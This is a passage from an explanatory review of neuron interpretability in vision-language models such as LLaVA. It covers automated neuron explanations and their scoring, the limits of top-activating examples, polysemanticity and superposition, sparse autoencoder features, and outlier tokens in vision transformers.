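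All three studies find many specialised neurons in the first half of the model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model combines image and text information there. Huo and colleagues propose three stages: the early layers align image features with the space of word vectors, the middle layers process them in a more general form, and the last layers prepare the answer.

However, the layers in which these neurons are found depend on the score used, even within one model. In Qwen2.5-VL, scoring by the difference from the average selects few neurons in layers 15 to 18, while scoring by the margin selects neurons more evenly across the middle and late layers. Zhao and colleagues describe the neurons as concentrated in "mid-to-late layers" in their introduction but in early to middle layers in their results.

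Some of the agreement could also come from the method. If activations are generally larger in some layers, a search for the highest mean or maximum will select more neurons there, whatever they respond to. Selecting by frequency has a similar problem, since neurons in some layers may vary more from one set of pictures to the next. Selecting the top 1% always returns 1% of the neurons, even if none is specialised. Zhao and colleagues could test this by shuffling the culture labels of their questions and repeating the selection. If the selected neurons were still concentrated in the first layer and layers 6 to 8, culture would not explain the concentration.

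## How are neuron maps turned into verbal explanations, and how well do the explanations predict activations?

A neuron's type gives only a rough idea of what it responds to. A visual neuron, for example, could be active on lamps, on roads or on anything red. A few of a neuron's maps often suggest what it responds to, but a model has too many neurons for people to study them all this way. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, write one-sentence explanations for a sample of neurons. They then tested how well each explanation predicts its neuron's activations and found that the predictions were poor on average. Their method builds on earlier work with image classifiers and text models.

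### Comparing a map with labelled regions

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues explained units of image classifiers without a language model. The classifiers were convolutional networks, an older design in which each unit also has a value at every position of a grid. Bau and colleagues combined several existing datasets into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

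For each unit, they found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarged its maps by bilinear interpolation and kept the areas above this value as a mask. They then compared the masks $M$ with the labelled regions $L$ of each concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The sums count pixels across images. If a mask covers three patches and a lamp covers only two of those patches, the IoU is 2/3, or 0.67. A unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector if that value is above 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it looks, since a mask that fills 0.5% of the pixels can't have an IoU above 0.1 with a concept that fills 5%, even if the whole mask lies on the concept.

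Raters also judged whether the labels fitted the highlighted regions of 15 images per unit. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 37% of the labels in the first layer of one network and 71% in its fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of human-written labels for the same layers.

The method can only find concepts on its list. A unit that responds to something not in Broden gets a low score, however consistent its responses are. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes later methods that also try combinations such as "cat OR dog", but these still need labelled data. A researcher could apply the method to visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5, since the COCO photographs used by Xu and colleagues come with outlines of 80 kinds of object, though these don't include lamps or roads.

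### Explain, simulate and score

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write the explanations for GPT-2's neurons, which avoided the need for a fixed list. They reasoned that a good explanation should let someone who hasn't seen the activations predict them.

GPT-4 receives five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron is highly active, along with the activations, and writes an explanation. In the next step, called simulation, a second run of GPT-4 receives only this explanation and some new text, and predicts the activation at every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

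*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. Bills and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of explanations score poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons are "not very interesting". Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them, but people still wrote better explanations.

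A high score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2's neurons are active on all texts that refer to the concept in the explanation and on no others. It found high error rates even for the explanations with the highest confidence.

### Adding images

To extend this method to LLaVA, Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4o the activations at image patches using the masked photographs from their neuron maps, in which active patches are more transparent. They could not list each patch with its activation, as they could with text tokens, because GPT-4o doesn't divide an image into the same patches as LLaVA. They also tried representing the patches with codes from a separate image tokenizer, but GPT-4o would have needed far too many examples to learn what the codes mean.

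The prompt to GPT-4o contains eight worked examples from other neurons, followed by five samples from the neuron being explained. GPT-4o receives masked photographs for a visual neuron, words with their activations for a text neuron, and both for a multimodal neuron. Its task is to describe in a single sentence what the neuron responds to.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the masked photographs with a neuron that is active on lamps. Five of its top pictures all show indoor scenes. From the plain photographs, GPT-4o concluded that the neuron responds to "things related to indoor settings or rooms", and from the masked ones to "things related to lamps". They give one other example and no scores for this comparison. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which adding heatmaps to the images raised the F1 score of its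 explanations by about 0.2 in early results, though those heatmaps showed attention rather than activations. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when an explanation misses samples that activate the unit and when it fits samples that don't.

In the simulation, GPT-4o uses the explanation to predict activations at text tokens, on the same scale from 0 to 10. It was too poor at locating things in an image to do this for patches, so Xu and colleagues used Grounded SAM 2, which takes a phrase and an image and marks the matching region. Patches inside the region get a predicted activation of 1, and all others get 0.

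The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $x_i$ and the predicted ones $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 for a perfect linear match, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if the prediction is exactly reversed. Xu and colleagues calculate it over only image tokens for visual neurons and text tokens for text neurons. For multimodal neurons, they average the image and text correlations.

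### The correlation on nine patches

Suppose a picture has only nine patches, and the explanation is "lamps". The neuron is active on three patches, and Grounded SAM 2 marks two of them as a lamp:

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean activation is 2 and the mean of the mask is 2/9. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 11. The squared deviations add up to 90 for the activations and 14/9 for the mask, so:

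$$r = \frac{11}{\sqrt{90}\,\sqrt{14/9}} \approx 0.93$$

If the mask also covered patches 3 and 4, the score would fall to 0.49. A mask on patches 3 and 4 alone would score −0.34. The score is undefined for an empty mask, because all predictions are then the same. The mask is empty whenever Grounded SAM 2 finds nothing that fits the explanation. Xu and colleagues don't say how they treat such cases, and counting them as zero would lower the average.

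The score also does not depend on the overall strength of the response. Unrounded activations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would give the same 0.93 as 9, 6 and 3. A correlation computed over a single picture therefore measures whether the explanation points to the right places in that picture, not whether the picture as a whole activates the neuron strongly.

### The scores

Xu and colleagues explained 800 neurons of each type in both models, chosen from those whose type was clear. They took the five samples for GPT-4o from the neuron's top 20, at ranks 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, and tested the explanation on ranks 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with explanations based on five random samples from the whole dataset, and tested these on the same top samples:

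| Neurons | LLaVA 1.5: top samples | LLaVA 1.5: random samples | InternVL 2.5: top samples | InternVL 2.5: random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

These scores are low. A correlation of 0.16 means that the prediction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in activation from patch to patch, and 0.24 means about 6%. Xu and colleagues print examples for three visual neurons, which they explain as responding to groups of people, roads and cakes. The six pictures score between 0.31 and 0.66, all about twice the average or more, so a reader who judges the method by them will overestimate how well it works.

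The comparison with random samples is more worrying for the visual neurons. A random photograph usually contains little that activates a given neuron, so GPT-4o had much less evidence to work from. Yet its explanations from random samples scored 0.140, nearly as high as the 0.160 for explanations from top samples. The small gain from top samples also appears in InternVL 2.5, so it is probably real, but Xu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between neurons. For text neurons, using top samples clearly helped, raising scores by about 0.09 in both models.

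One possible reason for the small gain is that even a vague explanation such as "people or objects" can score above zero. Grounded SAM 2 would mark the main subject of the photograph, and many visual neurons may be more active there than on the background. Randomly swapping explanations between neurons would show how much of the score this accounts for, but Xu and colleagues don't report such a test. If the wrong explanations averaged 0.13, most of the 0.160 would not depend on matching the explanation to the neuron.

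### Why the visual scores are low

The binary mask lowers the score because it can't match graded activations, but not by enough to explain a score of 0.160. In the nine-patch example, the best possible mask reaches a correlation of 0.93. Even if a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, with no gap between active and inactive patches, the best possible mask reaches about 0.80.

A larger source of error may be that Grounded SAM 2 marks the wrong region. It looks for objects that match a phrase, but some explanations don't name an object. One printed explanation, "scenes depicting groups of people gathered together", could mean the people or the whole scene. A neuron that responds only to the lampshade would also score badly with the explanation "lamps" if the mask includes the stand. GPT-4o simulates activations over words and Grounded SAM 2 simulates them over patches, so the lower scores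 of visual neurons don't prove that these neurons are harder to explain.

The explanation may also be wrong, or the neuron may respond to several unrelated things that no single sentence covers. The score doesn't separate these causes, but a researcher could separate some of them by hand-drawing the region each explanation describes for a few dozen neurons. If the hand-drawn masks scored 0.6 and Grounded SAM 2's masks scored 0.16 for the same explanations, the simulator would be the problem.

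In another respect, the test is too easy. The test pictures are not the ones GPT-4o explained, but they come from the same top 20 and may closely resemble them. If the top 20 all show lit desk lamps, the explanation "lamps" will score well even if the neuron doesn't respond to lamps that are switched off. The test includes no pictures on which the neuron is inactive, so it can't detect this error.

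### Which scores detect a bad explanation?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring an explanation. In one example, a neuron that is active on pets is tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of active pictures that fit the explanation, "animal" gets a perfect 1, just like "pet", because all three pets are animals. If the score is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron, "dog" also gets 1. With IoU, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

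They turned this into two tests. The first randomly removed half of the labels for the correct concept, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The second doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. Pearson correlation, IoU and three other scores passed.

However, correlation passed only when the test inputs were a random sample. Bills and colleagues test on a mix of highly activating and random excerpts. With such a mix, the correlation fell in only 60% of cases when Oikarinen and colleagues added the wrong labels. On neurons whose function they already knew, ordinary correlation picked out the correct explanation better than any other score, averaging 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on the mixed sample reached 0.66.

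Xu and colleagues use only top samples, which skews their test further in the same direction. Even a top picture has many inactive patches, though, and a mask that covers too many of them lowers the score, so the test is less one-sided than it sounds. Adding random pictures would still be an easy improvement, although researchers studying a neuron that responds to a rare concept would need many of these pictures to include any examples of it.

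### Scoring explanations of other units

Several recent studies explain the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that finds directions, called features, in a model's activations. Like a neuron, a feature has a value at every patch, so the methods can also be applied to neuron maps.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, replace the binary mask with graded predictions. They divide each image into a grid and have a model caption every cell. A language model then explains the feature from the captions and activations of five highly activating images. To test the explanation, a language model predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each patch of five other highly activating images and five random ones. The random images make this test harder than the one by Xu and colleagues,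 though it is still the kind of mix that Oikarinen and colleagues warn about. The quality of the explanations also depends heavily on the size of the grid cells. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score in a study with human participants. They also found that the score doesn't correlate with the usual measures of a sparse autoencoder, such as how sparse its features are, so those measures can't replace testing the explanations.

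*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) writes separate explanations for a feature's images and its text. It scores how similar the two explanations are using CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model, and calls the feature multimodal only if the scores exceed 0.8. Xu and colleagues' method writes one explanation for both the images and the text, and doesn't require them to match in meaning.

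*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) studies neurons and features in an image generator. One model writes an explanation from pictures with the active areas painted blue, and a second model decides whether a given picture fits the explanation. MLP neurons were generally less interpretable than features, but a few had extremely high scores. These few were active on connected areas of the picture with a consistent meaning.

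### Agents that run their own tests

The methods so far explain a neuron from a fixed set of examples, but an agent can choose its own. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, the first such system for images. MAIA uses GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, to write and run short programs. These can find the 15 images in a dataset that activate a neuron most, generate new images, or edit existing ones, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse. MAIA uses the neuron's activation on each image to revise its explanation.

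Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on neurons in three vision models, including CLIP's image encoder. For each explanation, they had GPT-4 describe images that should activate the neuron if the explanation is right, as well as neutral images. An image generator produced both sets, and they measured the neuron's average activation on each. MAIA beat an earlier method that only describes a neuron's top images, and often matched human experts who used the same tools. It still needed human guidance, because it tended to look for confirmation of its first hypothesis and to draw conclusions from too few images.

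*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a check against this. Its agent explains a vision model's output score rather than a single neuron, but the procedure would be the same for a neuron. The agent tests each explanation by generating pictures that should score high if it is right and others that should score low. If the results don't fit, it starts again, and it usually finishes after two to four rounds. In one case it first concluded that a model relies on educational settings to recognise teddy bears, then found that the highest scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear.

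The agent's accuracy was measured on models built to have known behaviour. When a model required two attributes at once, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A version without the check, modelled on MAIA, never found both in either case. The 20% figure matters for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, because they behave like the models where either attribute was enough.

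A simpler loop can also work. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a small language model proposes a concept, the method generates five pictures of it and measures the neuron's average activation, and the language model then proposes a better concept. The loop runs ten times. For one neuron, the concept changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting" and then to the broader "physical exercise".

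Their results depend heavily on the choice of score. AUC, the probability that a picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a control picture does, averages between 0.93 and 0.97 for the explanations from this loop, depending on the model and dataset. The correlation between a neuron's activations and each image's similarity to the explanation, as judged by another model, averages only 0.03 to 0.08. If a neuron responds to all kinds of sport, the explanation "weightlifting" can have a perfect AUC because every picture of weightlifting activates the neuron, but the correlation is lower because the neuron also responds to tennis. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this use of AUC favours explanations that are too narrow. Errors by the model that judges similarity also lower the correlation. An AUC of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that these explanations are better than those of Xu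 and colleagues, which score 0.16 on a different measure.

Comparing an agent's explanations with those of human experts also has problems. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studied agents that explain how parts of a language model work together on a task. The experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete, and the agent may have reproduced published findings from memory. Tests of an agent on LLaVA 1.5 should therefore avoid the neurons whose numbers and explanations Xu and colleagues have published.

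All these agents vary only the image. For a neuron in LLaVA's language model, an agent would also have to vary the text and which image it is paired with.

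## Do the strongest examples show everything a neuron responds to?

A neuron's type and verbal explanation both depend on its top examples. Xu and colleagues use the top 50 of 23,000 image-text pairs, or 0.2%. A viewer limited to these pairs shows only the neuron's strongest activations, and the other 99.8% of pairs may look quite different.

### Weaker activations

Suppose a neuron is strongly active on lamps and weakly active on dogs. The table gives its highest activation in each picture, with made-up numbers:

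| Pictures of | Number of pictures | Highest activation in each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 100 | 9 | 900 |
| Dogs | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
| Anything else | 19,900 | 0 | 0 |

The top 50 all show lamps, so anyone who looks at them will call this a lamp neuron. But the lamps contribute only 450 of the 6,900 total, or 6.5%, while the dogs contribute 87%. On the 0 to 10 scale, where the maximum activation of 9 scores 10, the dogs' activation of 2 scores 2.2, which is enough for Xu and colleagues to count an image token as highly active.

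A large sum doesn't prove that the weak responses matter, because an activation of 2 might have no effect on the rest of the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested whether weak responses matter in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 pictures. On average, the 100 pictures that activated a unit most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

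Each of those 100 pictures still had over seven times the effect of an average one. The totals also add up changes in either direction, so many tiny changes on weakly activating pictures can outweigh a few large ones even if the unit has no second role. However, some units clearly do have a second role. Unit 136 in the last group of layers is most active on snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. Unit 140 responds to birds throughout its activation range, but to different kinds at different levels.

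Earlier work on image classifiers suggests the same. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) includes random pictures from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for its most interpretable units. The units' descriptions fit the top 0.1% well, but many pictures in the wider samples were only slightly related to them. Descriptions of colours fit the wider samples better than descriptions of objects. In a set of 23,000 pictures, the top 1% is 230, so a list of the top 50 covers less than a quarter of it. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also found that a unit's explanation changes with the range of activations it is based on.

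### The same unit on different datasets

Top examples also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a text model from Google. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they took the final vector of a special token used as a summary of the whole sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 numbers a neuron and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each dataset.

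Neuron 221 showed a different pattern on each of three datasets, and each pattern would have been convincing by itself. On the Quora questions, it seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most began with dates, and in the novels they described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

To find out how common this is, they had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns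 on average. There were only 25 to 33 sets of each kind.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other within one dataset, but they will be about something else in another. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest also filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, although the illusion persisted without them.

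Some meanings did hold in all four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rises. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed the same trend in all four.

These neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, as in the definition by He and colleagues, so the result may not apply fully to MLP neurons. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect a single neuron to have its own meaning. There is less reason to expect this of a residual stream coordinate, so it is unsurprising that random directions produced just as many patterns.

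Later work has mostly confirmed a related point, that one unit can respond to different concepts at different activation levels. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts produce distinct distributions of values in the same coordinate of a transformer's hidden state. Units in ResNet-50, which have their own nonlinear function unlike those coordinates, also respond to different concepts at different activation levels. None of these studies repeats the four-dataset test on the MLP neurons of a vision-language model.

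That test would be worth running on LLaVA, because all the maps by Xu and colleagues come from COCO photographs. A neuron whose top examples there are lamps might be more active on X-rays or charts. A researcher could check this by recording the same neurons on documents, medical images and drawings, and comparing the raw maxima. It would also help to count how many neurons share a top example, since a few odd pictures could fill many lists, as the odd sentences did in BERT.

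### Polysemantic neurons

Sometimes the top examples alone show that a neuron responds to several things. Xu and colleagues show a visual neuron that is active on people in some pictures and on what they call brackets in others. One of their multimodal neurons responds to both doughnuts and carrots. A text neuron is most active on "There are" and "The table" in two descriptions and on "laptop", "monitor" and "mouse" in a third. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

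Xu and colleagues base these labels on the top 50 samples, so a second concept shows up only if it activates the neuron about as strongly as the first. They describe one lamp neuron as monosemantic, but it could also respond more weakly to something else, as the lamp neuron in the made-up example does.

It can also be hard to decide whether two things are unrelated. Xu and colleagues call a neuron that responds to aeroplanes and airports monosemantic, but they point out that these could count as two concepts or as one, aviation. Similarly, doughnuts and carrots could count as one concept, food. A researcher can test this with COCO's many pictures of pizza and cake, since a food neuron should respond to those too. For the aviation neuron, the most useful pictures would be an aeroplane alone in the sky and a terminal with no aeroplane in view, because aeroplanes and airports usually appear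 together. Such tests show which inputs activate the neuron, but the number of concepts still depends on how finely one divides those inputs.

### Superposition

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial models.

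For example, suppose a network has only four neurons, A to D. With one neuron per concept, it can represent four concepts. If each concept instead activates a pair of neurons, there is room for six:

| Concept | Doughnuts | Carrots | Lamps | Dogs | Trains | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |

A map of neuron A would show doughnuts, carrots and lamps, so the neuron would look polysemantic. The other active neuron still distinguishes these concepts when they occur separately. But doughnuts and ties together activate all four neurons, and so do carrots and trains, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are absent from most inputs.

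In this example, A and B together represent doughnuts, though no single neuron does. If real models work this way, some neurons will have mixed maps however many examples a researcher collects, and it would be better to draw maps for combinations of neurons.

A neuron that responds to both doughnuts and carrots may be an example of superposition, or it may detect something they have in common, such as an orange colour.

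### What to show beside the top examples

A random sample can reveal weak but common responses. In the example with lamps and dogs, 50 random pictures would include six or seven dogs on average, but would have only a 20% chance of including a lamp. Random samples therefore complement top examples. They also show how easily people find a pattern where there is none, as annotators did in 14% of the random sets of sentences.

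Drawing maps from the whole range of activations is more systematic. Oikarinen and Weng divide the range from zero to a unit's maximum into eight equal parts and plot the share of pictures in each part that belongs to each class. The plot for unit 136 shows the dogs clearly. The highest parts usually contain very few pictures, so a figure should give the number of pictures in each part. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a case in which examples from the middle of the range revealed a known bias in a classifier that the strongest examples didn't.

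A histogram of the neuron's activations shows how typical the printed maps are. The counts need a logarithmic scale because most values are usually close to zero and would otherwise hide the rest. For gated neurons, the histogram of products also includes negative values, which top examples never show, so researchers should look at the 50 lowest samples as well as the 50 highest.

Researchers can then test a particular explanation with contrasting inputs. If the explanation is "lamps", these might include switched-off lamps, bright windows and the same rooms without a lamp.

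An explanation can also cover more than a neuron's strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled and further terms. They used these sums to predict units' activations on random pictures, including the activations of MLP neurons in the last block of a vision transformer. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with the real activations, compared with 0.17 for the descriptions from *CLIP-Dissect*.

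### Sparse autoencoder features

If superposition is the cause of mixed maps, a researcher can look for the combinations directly. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on vectors recorded from a model that itself stays unchanged. For the vector $\mathbf{r}$ of one token, a simple version computes:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \mathbf{r}-\hat{\mathbf{r}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

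The list $\mathbf{f}$ is usually longer than $\mathbf{r}$, and each entry in $\mathbf{f}$ is the activation of one feature. The first part of the loss trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the original vector accurately, and the second part trains it to use few features at a time. Some versions drop the second part and keep only the largest activations, for example the top 20. In the example with four neurons, a successful autoencoder would find six features, one for each pair.

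Features have values at the same tokens as neurons, so researchers map them the same way. The values are never negative, and most are exactly zero, which leaves large parts of the map blank. A caption should identify the autoencoder a feature comes from, because feature numbers don't correspond across autoencoders.

### Are features more monosemantic than neurons?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model. To compare features with the original units, they measured how similar the pictures are that activate each unit. Their MonoSemanticity score is an average over pairs of pictures:

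$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

Here $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of pictures $n$ and $m$ as measured by another vision model, and $\tilde{a}_n$ is the unit's activation on picture $n$, rescaled from 0 to 1. The preprint's formula divides by the number of pairs instead. With that formula, a feature active on 1% of the pictures could never score above 0.0001, so the published scores only make sense with the division shown here.

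In CLIP, the best feature of each autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the best original unit scored 0.01. The averages were much closer, at 0.03 to 0.23 for features and 0.0135 for original units. In the last layer, about 90% of the features scored better even when there were no more features than original units, so the advantage doesn't come only from having more units.

However, the original units in this comparison are coordinates of CLIP's residual stream or final output, not MLP neurons, and the rescaling puts them at a disadvantage. If a coordinate ranges from −4 to 4, a value of zero becomes an activation of 0.5. Thousands of ordinary pictures with that activation then outweigh the few that activate the unit strongly. The original units all score about 0.0135 (±0.0003), which suggests that the score mostly reflects how similar random pictures are to each other. Features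 avoid this problem because they are zero on most pictures, so part of their lead comes from being sparse.

The score also depends on the model used to measure similarity. When Pach and colleagues used a version of CLIP, the same original units scored 0.48 on average and the features scored 0.52 to 0.63. They also asked 71 people to compare pairs of picture sets, and the majority picked the set with the higher score in 79% of 1,000 cases. But each set contained only a unit's top 16 pictures, so people never saw the pictures that produced weaker responses.

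Work on text models has used the same baseline. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that features overlap less between concepts than the original units, which are again coordinates of the hidden state. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* made the more relevant comparison, with MLP neurons in text models, and found only a small difference in interpretability. In the image generator mentioned earlier, features did beat most MLP neurons. Features therefore probably have some advantage over MLP neurons, but the gap between 0.01 and 1.00 is a poor measure of its size.

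### Criticisms of features, and replies

Autoencoder features seem less monosemantic for images than for text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-VL and found that layer 15 features had a MonoSemanticity score of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. The paper attributes this gap to training that treats each patch separately, although neighbouring patches often belong to the same object, and proposes a training method that accounts for this. Some of the gap may come from how the score measures similarity in each modality. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor a separate model to judge similarity.

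An autoencoder also loses information. With about 20 active features per vector, Pach and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced 64% to 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. Allowing more active features reduces the loss but makes the features less monosemantic. In one series, going from 1 active feature to 50 raised the reproduced share from 31% to 75%, while the average monosemanticity score fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Neurons don't have this problem, because their activations are the values the model itself computes.

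Critics can also object that features come from the autoencoder and that the model may not use them. Pach and colleagues offer some evidence against this. They inserted an autoencoder after LLaVA 1.5's vision encoder and raised a "pencil" feature at every image token. Given a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, the model wrote about pencils. The feature's direction clearly affects the output, but the researchers didn't try the same with neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that features are the better unit.

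Features have the same problem with top examples as neurons do. In a write-up they describe as work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied an autoencoder trained on a text-only model to the image tokens of a small LLaVA. Many of the features' existing descriptions, written for text, also fit the pictures. For example, a feature for ocean animals appeared for 77 of 100 pictures of dolphins. But a feature described as responding to cloud computing appeared for 89 of 100 pictures of clouds in the sky. The description may have been too narrow because the text examples behind it covered only one of the things that activate the feature.

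## Does a bright patch or word mean that the neuron responds to what is there?

A bright patch on a map shows where the token came from, but the information that activates the neuron may come from somewhere else. The neuron's only input is the token's vector, and attention has already added information from other patches to that vector. If a neuron in LLaVA 1.5 is bright on a patch of plain tablecloth next to a doughnut, it might respond to tablecloths or to doughnuts.

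This mixing happens in both the vision encoder, where every patch can receive information from every other patch, and the language model, where an image token can receive information only from earlier tokens. Experiments suggest that most information about an object still stays at the object's own tokens. The clearest exceptions are a few unusual tokens, mostly in the background.

### Outlier tokens in the vision encoder

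In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied tokens with unusually long vectors in DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. Most patch tokens at the encoder's output had lengths between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These outlier tokens lay mainly on patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as uniform background. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

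To find out what the tokens contain, they trained simple linear classifiers that receive one token from each image:

| What the classifier predicts | Accuracy from an ordinary token | Accuracy from an outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| The image's ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |

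An outlier token holds less information about its own patch than other tokens do, and often much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the encoder reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store global information. If such a token reached a language model, a neuron that responds to aircraft could appear bright on a patch of empty sky.

The advantage of outlier tokens is much smaller on ImageNet than in the other results, so it depends on the task. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates these tokens mainly with structure and texture rather than high-level concepts. Calling them a summary of the image may therefore be too simple.

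Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by training encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch. The encoder discards them at the end. With DINOv2, this raised the score on one dataset from 35.3 to 55.4 for a method that uses the encoder's features to find objects. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

### The neurons that create the outliers

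In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to a handful of neurons. They averaged each neuron's activation in layer 6 over 1,000 images, once at the strongest outlier patch and once at a random ordinary patch. Fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations at the outliers, and their activation maps match the positions of the outlier patches almost perfectly.

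They then tested whether the neurons control the outliers. For each neuron, they copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and they could also arrange several outliers in the shape of a heart. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

These neurons create long vectors in patches of sky or blank wall, and the rest of the encoder uses those vectors. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. Someone who saw only the neurons' maps might call them detectors of sky or blank walls, because the maps show where the neurons are active but not what they do there.

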